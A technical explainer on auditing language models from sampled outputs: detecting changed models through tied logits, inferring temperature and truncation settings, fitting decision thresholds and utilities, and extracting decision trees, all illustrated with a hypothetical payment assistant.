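At high temperatures the answers are close to an even split, and a somewhat larger gap would barely shift them. At low temperatures almost every answer is APPROVE, so most answers add little information. The best temperature is about 0.42 times the gap, where the preferred answer appears about 92% of the time. An investigator who doesn't know the gap can therefore adjust the temperature until the preferred answer appears at about that rate. If APPROVE appears in 73% of a first batch, lowering the temperature will make later answers more informative, and if it appears in 99%, raising the temperature will.

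Sampling at a low temperature is still the way to find the model's preferred answer with the fewest replies. At temperature 0.2, a single reply is the preferred answer 99.3% of the time, whereas at temperature 1 it takes 23 replies for the majority to be right 99% of the time. But a low temperature makes it harder to measure how strong the preference is. If 20 replies at temperature 0.1 are all APPROVE, the investigator can conclude with 95% confidence only that the gap is more than about 0.18, so the true gap could be 0.3 or 30. Even the 22,000 answers in the last row of the table would contain one REFER on average, and often none, in which case the investigator could not estimate the gap.

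If the two logits are exactly equal, however, p is 0.5 at every temperature. The information is then 0.25/T², which keeps growing as the temperature falls, from 0.25 at temperature 1 to 25 at temperature 0.1. At a low temperature, even a tiny difference between the logits makes the split lopsided. A small change that breaks the tie is therefore easy to detect, and if repeated answers stay evenly split, the logits must be almost exactly equal.

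### Ties as detectors of a changed model

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, use this sensitivity to find out whether a provider has changed the model behind an API. Their method, Black-Box Border Input Tracking (B3IT), uses only the first token of each reply. It relies on border inputs, where two or more tokens tie for the highest logit.

They begin with a general version of the calculation above. A model's behaviour depends on a long list of parameters, and an update moves them by some small amount ε in some direction h. The ease of detecting the update depends on a squared signal-to-noise ratio,

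$$\mathrm{SNR}^2(h) = \frac{1}{T^2}\, h^\top J_z^\top\, \Sigma(p)\, J_z\, h$$

where J_z is a matrix that records how fast each logit changes with each parameter, and Σ(p) is the covariance matrix of one draw from the output distribution. J_z h is the list of logit shifts that the update causes, per unit of ε. The whole expression is the variance of those shifts, with each token weighted by its probability, divided by T². If the update raises every logit equally, the variance is zero, as it should be, since the probabilities don't change. With two tokens, the formula reduces to p(1 − p)/T² times the squared change in their gap, which is the information from the previous section.

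Chauvin and colleagues prove that no test can do better than this ratio allows when the change is small and the number of samples is large. If the investigator already knows the original distribution, the best possible test needs about 10.8/(ε² × SNR²) answers to keep both false alarms and missed changes at 5%. Suppose an update shifts the gap between APPROVE and REFER by 0.1. At the amount where APPROVE has probability 0.731 at temperature 1, detecting the shift takes about 5,500 answers at that temperature and roughly 200,000 at temperature 0.1. At an amount where the two logits tie, it takes about 4,300 answers at temperature 1 and about 43 at temperature 0.1.

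Their main theorem describes what happens as the temperature approaches zero. If a single token has the highest logit, the signal-to-noise ratio falls to zero, because the probability of every other token shrinks exponentially, much faster than 1/T² grows. If two or more tokens tie for the highest logit, the covariance matrix approaches a fixed value while 1/T² keeps growing, so the ratio grows without bound for almost every direction of change. They call this sharp divide a phase transition. The transition doesn't depend on the model's particular weights, so someone with no access to them can exploit it.

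Two logits would almost never be equal in exact arithmetic, but Chauvin and colleagues found many apparent ties in practice. They attribute these to rounding, which can make nearby logits identical, and to system nondeterminism. Nondeterminism makes exact replication difficult, but the method probably needs it at temperature zero, where fully repeatable software would return the same token every time. In their laboratory tests, the team mixed their own requests with simulated traffic to reproduce this nondeterminism.

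#### Finding border inputs and monitoring them

To find border inputs, the investigator sends very short prompts, ideally of a single token, three times each at the lowest available temperature, and keeps those that return more than one distinct first token. Three identical replies don't prove that one first token is clearly the most likely, since an evenly split input gives them a quarter of the time. But missing some border inputs does no harm, because the aim is only to find a few with few requests. If a fraction f of the prompts are evenly split, finding one takes an expected 4/f requests with up to two draws per prompt and 4/f − 2/3 with up to three. At f = 1%, that is 400 requests and 399.3, so the advantage of a third draw is negligible. A fourth draw would raise the expected number to about 456, and would lower it only if more than three quarters of the prompts were border inputs.

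The investigator then samples each border input many times to record which tokens tie, and later samples it again. The basic test reports a change whenever a token appears in one of the two samples but not in the other. If k tokens tie and the two samples contain n₁ and n₂ answers, the probability of a false alarm is at most

$$k\left(1-\tfrac{1}{k}\right)^{n_1} + k\left(1-\tfrac{1}{k}\right)^{n_2}$$

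The usual sign of a changed model is that only one of the tied tokens still appears. The test then misses the change only if the original sample contained just that token, which has a probability of at most k^(−n₁). Chauvin and colleagues prove that, for two tied tokens and samples of equal size, no test can bring the sum of the two error probabilities below 2^(−(n+1)). The upper bound they prove for their own test is about ten times as large, and both bounds halve with every extra answer.

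The false alarm rate of this basic test depends heavily on the number of later answers. With 50 original answers and only three later ones, an unchanged pair of tied tokens would trigger a false alarm 25% of the time, and at least one of five such prompts would do so 76% of the time. Ten later answers per prompt would reduce the rate to about 0.2% for each prompt. The team used 50 original answers and three later ones on each of five prompts in their experiments, but they didn't apply the basic test. They computed the total variation distance between the original and later frequencies for each prompt, then compared the average across prompts with a threshold. With an evenly tied pair and three later answers, the distance is 0.25 on average if nothing has changed and 0.5 if one token has taken over.

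#### Results on altered models and commercial services

To measure accuracy on known changes, Chauvin and colleagues altered nine open models with between 0.5 and 9 billion parameters by fine-tuning them (further training on new examples), deleting some of their weights, or adding random noise. Out of 20,000 prompts per model, between 105 and 1,182 (roughly 0.5% to 6%) were border inputs.

B3IT's AUC, the probability that it scores an altered model higher than an unaltered one, averaged 0.90 across models and alterations. Checking once an hour for a year would cost $2.20 at the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. For the same money, the next best text-only method, which compares longer sampled replies, reached an AUC of 0.61, and it needed $67 a year to reach 0.88. A method that uses log-probabilities did slightly better than B3IT. After a single step of fine-tuning on one example, perhaps the smallest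 update a developer would make, B3IT still had an AUC of 0.87. Sampling five border inputs ten times each worked better than sampling one 50 times.

The team then searched for border inputs on 131 commercial endpoints (each a particular model on a particular provider's service), covering 78 models and 34 providers. Using up to 1,000 prompts per endpoint, they found at least one on 73% of the endpoints. Doubling the number of prompts raised this to 76%, and including endpoints that return their reasoning text raised it to 78%. They found five or more on 69%. They had excluded endpoints that cost more than 50 cents per million tokens on average, so these figures describe cheap models and provide little evidence about the most capable ones.

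Border inputs depend on both the model and how a provider runs it. The team found none for DeepSeek-V3.2 in about 6,000 requests to DeepSeek's own service, but found dozens for the same model on several other companies' services. Overall, the odds that an input was a border input on one endpoint were 2.4 times as high if it was one on another provider's endpoint for the same model. For endpoints serving different models, the factor was only 1.07. This helps detect substitutions, because a border input for one model is unlikely to remain one when another model replaces it.

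For continuous monitoring, Chauvin and colleagues used an earlier set of 93 endpoints, of which 53 had at least one border input. They sampled these daily for 23 days and counted a change as persistent if the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above it for at least four. Eight endpoints met this criterion. One of the providers, Together AI, confirmed one change in its public changelog, which says that on 29 January it redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B. Two other changes may have been similar substitutions. The rest have no independent confirmation, and nobody knows how many changes the method missed, so the trial doesn't establish B3IT's error rates on live services, though it does show that the method is practical and cheap.

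B3IT requires the caller to be able to set the temperature to its minimum and see the first token. Several of the newest flagship models allow neither. At a fixed temperature of 1, many inputs return more than one token, so three draws no longer identify the ties. A tie found some other way would carry only a hundredth of the information it carries at temperature 0.1. Hidden reasoning is also an obstacle, because the first visible token comes after a long random text. Two of the 131 endpoints, both serving OpenAI's open gpt-oss models through Amazon, failed for this reason.

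Answers at temperature zero can also be misleading. On many endpoints, they differed from what answers at very low temperatures would suggest. Chauvin and colleagues suspect that providers' software treats zero as a special case. An investigator who wants to know how a model behaves at a low temperature should sample at that temperature rather than assume that answers at zero approximate it.

### What truncation removes

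Changing the temperature alters how often each token appears but leaves every token some chance of appearing, whereas truncation sets some of those chances to exactly zero. If the payment assistant runs at temperature 1 with top-p at 0.7, APPROVE's probability of 0.731 exceeds the threshold on its own, so the system discards REFER. The assistant will then approve every payment of that amount, and even a million samples would not reveal that the model assigns REFER a probability of 0.269.

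Rescaling also hides how much probability the system has removed. In Google's example, top-p sampling raised the probabilities of tokens A and B from 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.6 and 0.4. Someone who sees only the 60–40 split can't tell whether A and B had half of the original probability or all of it. Their ratio is still 3 to 2 because rescaling multiplies both probabilities by the same number. Samples from a truncated distribution therefore reveal the relative probabilities of the surviving tokens, but only that the removed tokens ranked lower.

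The sample alone can't rule out that a missing token is just rare. If REFER doesn't appear in 300 answers, the investigator can say with 95% confidence that the service, as it currently runs, returns it less than 1% of the time. This holds with or without truncation, but it doesn't apply to the underlying model, which might return REFER regularly under different settings.

A caller who can change the temperature may be able to restore tokens that top-p sampling removed. If the software applies temperature before top-p, raising the temperature to 2 lowers the probability of APPROVE to 0.622, which is below the top-p threshold of 0.7, so the system also keeps REFER. Lowering the temperature can remove tokens. For example, a top-p setting of 0.8 keeps both answers at temperature 1 but removes REFER at 0.5, where APPROVE has probability 0.881. Changing the temperature cannot restore tokens removed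 by top-k sampling, which keeps the same k tokens at every temperature because temperature doesn't change the ranking of tokens.

### Recovering the settings from outside

In 2023, two groups showed how to infer a model's temperature and truncation settings from its sampled outputs. In both studies, the researchers could look up or estimate the underlying model's probabilities, which is much harder with today's commercial models.

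#### Temperature

Naseh, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *Stealing the Decoding Algorithms of Language Models*, resolve the ambiguity between gap and temperature with a reference: the model's own probabilities at temperature 1. If these are p_i and p_j for two tokens, and the service returns the tokens with frequencies p′_i and p′_j, then

$$T = \frac{\ln(p_i/p_j)}{\ln(p'_i/p'_j)}$$

The top of the fraction is the logit gap, and the bottom is that gap divided by the temperature. For the payment assistant, the reference probabilities of 0.731 and 0.269 make the top 1, and the observed frequencies of 0.881 and 0.119 make the bottom 2, so the temperature is 0.5. Naseh and colleagues prove that the formula still works under top-k sampling, top-p sampling or both, because the rescaling cancels out of the ratio. Both tokens must remain after truncation and have different probabilities. Tied tokens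 are ideal for detecting a changed model, but they can't be used here because they give zero divided by zero.

They tested the formula on their own installations of GPT-2, an early open model from OpenAI, by repeatedly generating the next word after "Students opened their". A thousand samples were too few for a good estimate, but 10,000 were enough. For nine combinations of temperature and truncation, the estimates were between 0.002 and 0.010 too high. On GPT-3, OpenAI's next model, they were within about 0.005 of the true value. On GPT-Neo, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, they were 0.013 to 0.020 too high when the service used temperature alone.

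These errors are small because the reference model was the right one. The estimated temperature is proportional to the gap in the reference model, so if the investigator uses a similar model with a gap of 1.2 where the real one has 1, the estimate will be 0.6 instead of 0.5, however many samples they collect. Naseh and colleagues list three possible references: log-probabilities from the service, the public base model if the service only adds its own prompt to it, and a stolen copy. For services that add a hidden prompt, they recommend sending a long text of the kind the service normally handles, because the hidden prompt then has little effect on the next word.

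#### Top-k

Top-k sampling allows k distinct tokens after every prompt, so an investigator can find k without a reference model by sampling the next token repeatedly and counting the distinct results. This may take many samples, because the least likely of the k tokens can be rare. On GPT-2, Naseh and colleagues used 700 samples for k = 30 and 8,000 for k = 100. With a temperature of 0.8, which makes unlikely tokens even rarer, they used 1,500 and 20,000 respectively.

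Ippolito, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Reverse-Engineering Decoding Strategies Given Blackbox Access to a Language Generation System*, reduce the number of samples needed by choosing prompts with many almost equally likely continuations. If all k tokens that survive truncation were equally likely, more than 2k ln k samples would find them all with probability at least 1 − 1/k. For k = 40, that is about 300 samples. If the rarest token's probability is as low as 1/(ck), ck replaces k in the formula, and with c = 5 about 2,100 samples are needed.

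The researchers used two prompts, one asking for randomly chosen nouns and the other for randomly chosen adverbs, each with 16 examples. They sampled both prompts in batches of 100, up to 3,200 times each, and stopped once both had produced the same number of distinct tokens and every token had appeared at least twice. They tested 100 systems for each of four open models, with k between 1 and 500. The estimate of k was exactly right for 0% to 44% of the systems, depending on the model, and within 5 of the true value for 71% to 81%. Most of the failures occurred when k was above about 300, and few services use values that high.

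#### Top-p

Top-p sampling keeps more tokens when probability is spread across many of them and fewer when it is concentrated on a few, so the number of distinct tokens varies from prompt to prompt. Ippolito and colleagues use this to distinguish top-p from top-k sampling. A prompt to be completed with an adverb has hundreds of plausible continuations, and one to be completed with a month has about a dozen. If both return the same number of distinct tokens, the service probably uses top-k sampling, and if the numbers stay far apart however many samples the researchers draw, it doesn't. The two methods can't be told apart at the extremes. For example, both are greedy decoding when they keep only the most likely token.

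Estimating p again requires a reference. Naseh and colleagues divide a token's reference probability by its observed frequency. In Google's example, 0.3 divided by 0.6 gives 0.5, the share of the original probability that the system kept. This is the largest value p could have, since any p above 0.3 and up to 0.5 would keep the same two tokens. Repeating the calculation with other prompts narrows the range. If the service also uses a temperature, they first estimate the temperature and adjust the reference for it. With GPT-2, their estimates of p were within 0.004 of the true value.

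Ippolito and colleagues instead sample 3,000 times from each of two prompts and count the distinct months and dates returned. If seven different months appear, they add up the seven largest month probabilities in the reference model. They then average the results from the two prompts. The table shows how often the estimate was within 0.05 of the true value, over 100 systems for each model.

| Model behind the service | GPT-2 Base as reference | GPT-3 Davinci as reference |
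|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Base | 93% | 8% |
| GPT-2 XL | 82% | 7% |
| Pythia 2.7B | 88% | 7% |
| BLOOM 3B | 77% | 7% |
| GPT-3 Davinci | 23% | 51% |

The small open models are similar enough to substitute for one another, but GPT-3 Davinci and the small models are poor substitutes for each other. Estimates for an unfamiliar commercial model therefore deserve little confidence.

Ippolito and colleagues estimated the truncation threshold p for the December 2022 and January 2023 versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT. Four prompts, each sampled between 115 and 500 times, gave estimates of 0.74, 0.79, 0.84 and 0.86, with an average of 0.81. One prompt asked for the roll of a twenty-sided die, and ChatGPT returned only 14 of the 20 numbers. A fair die would miss any given number in 115 rolls only about 0.3% of the time, so chance doesn't explain the six missing numbers. Truncation could explain them, but so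 could very low probabilities in the model itself. The team could not verify the estimate, and their method assumes that ChatGPT used a temperature of 1. A lower temperature would have reduced the number of surviving tokens and made p look smaller than it was.

#### Combined settings and misleading cases

When a service applies top-k sampling and then top-p sampling, separating their effects takes far more work. Naseh and colleagues compare two prompts and search for a value of k that fits both. They estimate that all stages of their method together take about 400,000 requests in this worst case, which would have cost between $0.80 and $40 on the four GPT-3 models then on sale. On GPT-2, they estimated k as 28 and 35 when the true values were 30 and 40, and p as 0.82 and 0.83 when the true value was 0.80. In a separate test with 100 randomly configured systems, they identified the type of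 decoding correctly every time.

They also tested a defence in which the provider replaces about a tenth of the generated tokens with ones chosen at random from the most likely candidates. This raised the estimate for a true temperature of 0.9 to 1.07, and the estimate for a true p of 0.8 to 0.90. The texts became only slightly less predictable by the usual measure, so a provider could accept this change.

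Other causes can produce the same patterns. Ippolito and colleagues point out that a service that caches answers or reuses random seeds will look as if it used greedy decoding. A service that sends each request to one of several different models, all decoding greedily, will look as if it used top-k sampling with a small k. The checks for caching and drift in the previous section therefore need to come before estimating the settings.

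Hidden reasoning would make even the top-k count unreliable, although that count needs no reference. Each reasoning text leads to its own set of k possible answer tokens, and the investigator sees these sets mixed together. The number of distinct tokens could then be well above k and differ between prompts, as if the service used top-p sampling.

*Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) considers asking the model directly for its temperature. In one test at a low temperature, Google's Gemini Pro 1.0 replied that it had no direct access to its internal parameters. The paper argues that a correct answer would require a causal connection between the setting and the report, and that the only one available is through the text the model has already written, which tends to be more erratic at high temperatures. An investigator can also read that text and compare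 many samples of it, whereas the model's reply is only one more sample from the distribution being studied.

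## Fitting a decision rule to choices that vary

Repeated requests at one amount show how often the payment assistant approves that amount. To predict how it will treat next month's payments, the company needs a rule that covers every amount and perhaps other features, such as whether the payee is new. An investigator can estimate this rule by varying these features systematically, repeating each request, and fitting a formula for the probability of each answer.

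### A threshold and how sharply the model applies it

Suppose the gap between the logits of APPROVE and REFER falls steadily as the amount x rises. The probability of approval then follows a logistic curve:

$$P(\text{APPROVE} \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{(x-\theta)/s}}$$

Here θ is the threshold, the amount at which both answers are equally likely, and s sets how gradual the switch is. Let the true values be θ = $4,050 and s = $500, so that the logit gap of 1 from the earlier examples occurs at $3,550. We can infer logit gaps from samples only relative to the temperature, so s depends on the temperature, and doubling the temperature would double s.

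Greedy decoding makes the threshold easy to find. If the assistant approves $0 and refers $6,400, the switch lies in one of 64 steps of $100. The investigator asks about $3,200, gets APPROVE and discards the lower half, then continues with $4,800, $4,000, $4,400, $4,200 and $4,100. Each answer halves the possibilities, so six requests place the switch between $4,000 and $4,100. But the investigator learns nothing about the slope, because the six answers would be the same whether s were $50 or $5,000. The slope matters at temperature 1, where an assistant with s = $500 approves 13% of $5,000 payments and one with s = $50 approves almost none.

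This search is also unreliable with sampled answers, because a single unlikely reply sends it permanently into the wrong half. With s = $500, six single replies at temperature 1 would lead to the right step only about 7% of the time. Spreading many requests over a range of amounts works better. The table shows a typical result with 100 requests at each of six amounts.

| Amount | Approvals out of 100 | Fitted probability |
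|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 100 | 0.998 |
| $2,000 | 98 | 0.983 |
| $3,000 | 89 | 0.889 |
| $4,000 | 52 | 0.521 |
| $5,000 | 13 | 0.129 |
| $6,000 | 2 | 0.020 |

The usual way to fit the curve is maximum likelihood, which means finding the θ and s that make the observed counts most probable. Here the estimates are about $4,043 for the threshold and $501 for s, with standard errors of about $71 and $41, so 600 answers determine both fairly well.

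Most of the information comes from amounts near the threshold. Answers at the threshold are the most informative about θ but add almost nothing to the estimate of s. The best amounts for measuring s lie about 2.4 times s on either side, where the approval rate is about 92% or 8%. An investigator can therefore start with a coarse set of amounts and place later requests around the estimated threshold. *ALINE* (2025) presents a method for choosing each query based on earlier answers, and reports that the method also concentrated its queries near the estimated threshold when the aim was to estimate threshold and slope.

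Psychologists fit such curves to people's judgements, and *A Costly-information Foundation for Psychometric Curves* (2026) notes that they often add lapse rates, which keep the curve from reaching 0 or 1. If the assistant referred 2% of all payments for reasons unrelated to the amount, it would refer about 2% at $1,000, where the logistic curve predicts 0.2%. Without lapse rates, a fit could match the extra referrals only by flattening the whole curve. Measuring lapses requires many answers far from the threshold. *ALINE* found that an established method, QUEST+, estimated lapse rates poorly because it chose its queries mainly to estimate the threshold and slope. A later section discusses whether a lapse is a mistake or part of the model's preferences.

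The same approach handles several features. If a new payee lowers the logit gap by 1, the threshold for new payees falls by s, from $4,050 to $3,550. The investigator should measure this effect by testing every amount with both kinds of payee. In the company's own records, new payees might also ask for larger sums, which would make the two effects hard to separate. Testing every combination also reveals interactions that testing one feature at a time can miss, such as a new payee mattering only above a certain amount. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) found that language models used as judges gave verdicts under a full set of rules that were inconsistent with their verdicts when they applied the rules separately.

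Expressing the effect of a new payee as $500 puts a price on it. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) likewise infers willingness to pay from a language model's choices. It cites Chen and co-workers, who found irregular boundaries when models chose between money and comfort. A smooth curve would hide such irregularities, but comparing the observed and fitted frequencies at each amount, as in the table, can reveal them.

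### Testing which parts of a prompt matter

A planned experiment needs a list of features, but a prompt can contain hundreds of details that might affect the answer. One way to narrow them down is to change a single detail and test whether the output distribution shifts. Suppose the assistant approves 73 of 100 requests at $3,550, and 88 of 100 when the request also contains the word "urgent". If the word made no difference, a gap of 15 percentage points or more would arise less than 1% of the time.

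Longer answers need a different measure, which Rauba and colleagues proposed in *Quantifying perturbation impacts for large language models* (2024) and developed further in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025). They sample answers to the original and altered prompts and convert each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The variation among answers to the original prompt shows how much difference to expect from sampling alone. Comparing the two sets of answers against this baseline gives an effect size and a p-value.

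The method works with any model that can be sampled and any change to the prompt, but it assumes that embeddings are close together exactly when people would judge the answers similar. "Approve the payment" and "Do not approve the payment" share most of their words, and if an embedding placed them close, the method would understate a complete reversal.

The effect size matters because a large enough sample can make a trivial shift statistically significant. An investigator who tests 20 irrelevant details at the 5% level should expect one false alarm. The measured effect also depends on the payment amount used in the test. Raising the logit gap by 1 lifts the approval rate from 73% to 88% at $3,550, but only from 99.8% to 99.9% at $1,000. Someone who tested the word "urgent" only on small payments would probably conclude that it has no effect.

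### Utilities from forced choices

Many decisions are choices between two options, with no single quantity to vary. Random-utility models give each option a score, called its utility, plus some random variation, and assume that the option with the higher total wins each time. In the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of choosing option i over option j is

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u_i - u_j)}}$$

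which is softmax applied to two options. The model makes testable predictions. If A beats B with odds of 3 to 1 and B beats C with odds of 2 to 1, A should beat C with odds of 6 to 1.

Thurstone's model draws each utility from a normal distribution with its own mean μ and variance σ². This gives

$$P(i \succ j) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_i - \mu_j}{\sqrt{\sigma_i^2 + \sigma_j^2}}\right)$$

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If the means differ by 1 and both variances are 1, the probability is 0.76. An option with a large variance produces less predictable choices against every rival, which the Bradley–Terry model cannot represent.

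Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, fitted Thurstone's model to the choices of 23 language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth, and asked each model which of two it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as a reply. They presented each pair in both orders and, in most experiments, sent each prompt ten times at temperature 1. Testing all 124,750 pairs this way would take about 2.5 million requests per model, so they began with randomly selected pairs, fitted the utilities, and then chose further pairs with similar fitted means and few previous comparisons.

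The fitted utilities predicted held-out choices more accurately for larger models. Circular preferences, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, occurred less than 1% of the time in the largest models. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) repeated the procedure on seven newer models and four kinds of outcome. Across the 28 combinations, the fitted utilities predicted between 89% and 100% of held-out choices, averaging 94%.

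In the original study, this accuracy measures only how often the fit picks the option that the model chose more often. It therefore supports the ranking of outcomes more strongly than the sizes of the gaps between their utilities. Some of the best-known results of Mazeika and colleagues depend on those sizes. They fitted the curve U(N) = a ln N + b to the utility of saving N lives in each country, and concluded that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. Solving this equation for N requires an exponential, which magnifies errors in the utilities. If a is 0.5, an error of 0.5 in a utility changes the exchange rate by a factor of 2.7.

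### Order, wording and the limits of fitted preferences

Critics object that some of these apparent preferences come from how the question is asked. For example, some models choose "A" whichever outcome it stands for. Mazeika and colleagues respond that models do this when they are indifferent but must choose. GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders when choosing between $3,000 and a car, but it consistently chose the money at $10,000 and the car at $1,000. Averaging over both orders turns "always A" into a 50–50 preference, which made the fitted utilities predict held-out choices much better.

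This evidence suggests that the order effect masks a preference, but it doesn't establish that "always A" means indifference. A fixed bias towards "A", added to an ordinary preference, would produce the same pattern. Suppose an AI's utility for x is 1 higher than for y, and being listed first adds 4 to an option's score. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the AI chooses x 99.3% of the time when x comes first and 4.7% when x comes second. The average is 52%, which looks like indifference, although the AI would choose x 73% of the time without the bias. Fitting a separate term for position recovers the utility difference of 1.

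A correction for option order in one question format may not carry over to others. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) audited several models and found mostly small order effects, except in GPT-5-mini. That model favoured the first option by 15.8 percentage points when restating its answer freely, but favoured the last by 12.9 points in forced choices and 23.3 points in yes-or-no questions.

The answer options can also change the result. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) asked GPT-4o to compare the value of lives in 11 countries. On a four-point scale with no neutral option, the model favoured some countries over others. On a five-point scale, it chose "No preference" for every pair. The study averaged ratings and did not calculate exchange rates, so it is not an exact replication. Forcing a choice may also reveal a slight preference that a neutral option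 hides. Still, if a ranking disappears when the model can decline to rank, it is weak evidence of what the model would do in other situations.

Mazeika and colleagues did test other changes in wording. In GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the utilities remained highly correlated across seven languages, altered punctuation, different option labels and rephrased questions. But the correlation over a wide range of outcomes can stay high even when the small gaps between similar outcomes, such as lives saved in two countries, change a lot. Other rewordings have much larger effects. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) gave 82 models two logically equivalent descriptions of a voting problem, with 20 trials each. The models chose one particular option 4.3% of the time under one description and 68.8% of the time under the other.

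A rule that predicts one kind of choice almost perfectly may not predict other behaviour. Zhou and Ackerman told models that if their essay, translation or other piece of work won a competition, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome. Independent language models then judged the work in pairs without seeing the incentive. Work done for an outcome the model had ranked high beat work done for a low-ranked one 51.2% of the time (95% interval 48.7% to 53.6%). Work done after a direct appeal to make an effort won 76.8% of comparisons, so the models could produce better work and the judges could recognise it.

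### Decision trees and what they leave out

A single curve or list of utilities becomes unwieldy when a decision depends on many features in different combinations. A decision tree represents the decision as a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the amount exceeds $4,050 and whether the payee is new, that lead to an action. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced VIPER, a widely used method for fitting such a tree to a policy, which is a rule that selects an action in each situation. The original policies in that paper were neural networks that played simple games or balanced a pole on a cart.

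VIPER first runs the original policy and records each situation with the action taken. It fits a decision tree to these records, runs the tree, and records the action the original policy would have taken in the situations the tree reached. These new records include situations that arise from the tree's mistakes. VIPER then fits a new tree to all the records so far, repeats the cycle, and keeps the best tree.

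Some mistakes matter more than others, so VIPER gives each situation s a weight of

$$V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

where Q(s,a) is the total reward expected after action a, and V(s) is the reward expected from the original policy's choice. The weight is the cost of the worst possible action. Bastani and colleagues construct a case in which one policy disagrees with the original less often than another but performs far worse, because its few disagreements are in critical situations. With these weights, trees of fewer than 1,000 nodes played Pong perfectly, and they were about a tenth of the size of trees from an earlier method without the weights. The team could also check a tree mathematically. In a simplified version of Pong, this check found a starting position from which the tree lost, and a slightly longer paddle fixed the problem.

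VIPER's trees are deterministic, so they discard the probabilities of a stochastic policy. A tree fitted to the payment table would approve payments up to $4,000 and refer those of $5,000 or more. It would match 524 of the 600 answers (87%), and no other deterministic rule based on the amount could match more. It would refer every $5,000 payment, although the assistant approves 13% of them. All the disagreement comes from randomness that the tree cannot represent, though it could be mistaken for the result of a slightly wrong rule.

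If the original policy has no Q-function, VIPER uses the log-probability of each action instead. At $3,550, if APPROVE is taken as the assistant's choice, the weight equals the logit gap of 1. The weight falls to zero at the threshold, where the answers are most random. The probabilities thus affect which situations the tree gets right, but the tree doesn't output them. An investigator who wants to keep them can fit a tree to all the repeated answers and store the approval rate at the end of each branch instead of a single action.

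Trees have other limits. If the assistant refers any payment above a tenth of the account balance, a tree that tests one feature at a time needs many separate thresholds for amount and balance to approximate this simple rule. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that people cannot work through very deep trees by hand, even though every step is explicit. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) notes that the extracted policy performs poorly when a tree is a poor approximation of the original.

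For a model that reads free text, the investigator also has to find the features. *J-Miner* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) did this for language models fine-tuned to sort texts into two classes. Averaged over six tasks, its rules reproduced 76.7% of the models' decisions with one feature and 88.8% with 16. A small separate program can then estimate the features from the text, so the rules run without the original model. But finding the features requires access to the model's internal activations, which an outside party doesn't have.

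*Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) works from outputs alone. Language models compare pairs of items and explain their choices, and a statistical choice model combines the explanations into a short list of features. The method recovered features significantly better than asking a language model for them directly, even when that model was GPT-5.4 with high reasoning effort. An appendix extends the method to auditing a language model's own decisions. But the method relies on the reasons models give, and a model may not mention everything that influences its choice.

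### Asking the model for its rule

The payment assistant might report that it refers payments above $5,000 when the threshold estimated from its sampled decisions is $4,050. Getting this report takes a single request, but checking its accuracy requires comparing it with the fitted rule.

*Self-Interpretability* (2025) compared the weights that models gave to features when making choices with the weights they reported. The researchers trained models to choose between options, such as two condominiums, on behalf of imaginary people, each with randomly selected feature weights. They estimated the models' learned weights from 5,000 pairwise choices. They asked the models how heavily they were weighting each feature in separate conversations, so that the models could not work out the answer from their earlier choices.

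*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), a review of such experiments, reports that the weights inferred from choices correlated with the intended weights at 0.84 and 0.87. The weights the models stated correlated with those that drove their choices at 0.54 and 0.50. Models without the special training could not guess the weights (correlations of 0.10 and −0.01), so the trained models' statements contained some information. But a correlation of 0.54 accounts for only 29% of the variation, so stated weights are a poor substitute for fitting the choices. The review adds that training may have taught the models facts about their preferences, which they could recall without observing how they make a decision.

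A model can also describe a probability correctly but fail to follow it. In *Flipping Against All Odds*, Xiao, Zenn and colleagues (2025) asked four models to return 1 with a stated probability and 0 otherwise. They tested 101 probabilities from 0 to 1, with 100 separate requests for each. Llama-3.1-70B was good at judging whether a set of computer-generated flips came from a given probability, but its own flips were biased towards 1. Averaged over four ways of phrasing the request, its frequencies differed from the stated probabilities by about 0.20. A perfect random generator would be off by about 0.03 with samples of this size.

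Llama's average error was 0.25 when the prompt gave only the probability of 1, and 0.12 with the best phrasing that gave both probabilities. The best phrasing varied between models, and asking for longer reasoning did not reliably help.

The team reduced the bias further by adapting a standard technique, rejection sampling. A program flips a fair coin and shows the result to the model, which decides whether to accept it. To produce 1 with probability 0.731, the model should accept every 1 and accept a 0 with probability 0.269/0.731, or 0.368. Then 73.1% of the accepted flips are 1s. The model still has to make a random decision, but part of the randomness now comes from the program. Llama's average error fell to 0.06. An operator who wants the payment assistant to refer a random 27% of requests for checking therefore cannot rely on putting that figure in the prompt, and would do better to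 have ordinary software make the draw.

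## Extracting a state machine from queries or recorded runs

The rules in the previous section treat each request on its own. Suppose instead that after two requests in a session with bank details that don't match the company's records, the payment assistant refers every later payment in that session, however small. No formula based on the current amount and payee can reproduce this. A table with an answer for every possible history could, but even with two kinds of request, ordinary and mismatched, there are 2,047 histories of up to ten requests.

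The system's behaviour depends only on whether the session has contained no mismatched requests, one, or at least two. A state is a group of histories after which the system behaves in the same way, whatever comes next. A state machine lists the states, the answer in each, and the state each request leads to. Here, three states replace the 2,047 rows and also cover longer sessions.

### Angluin's L* algorithm

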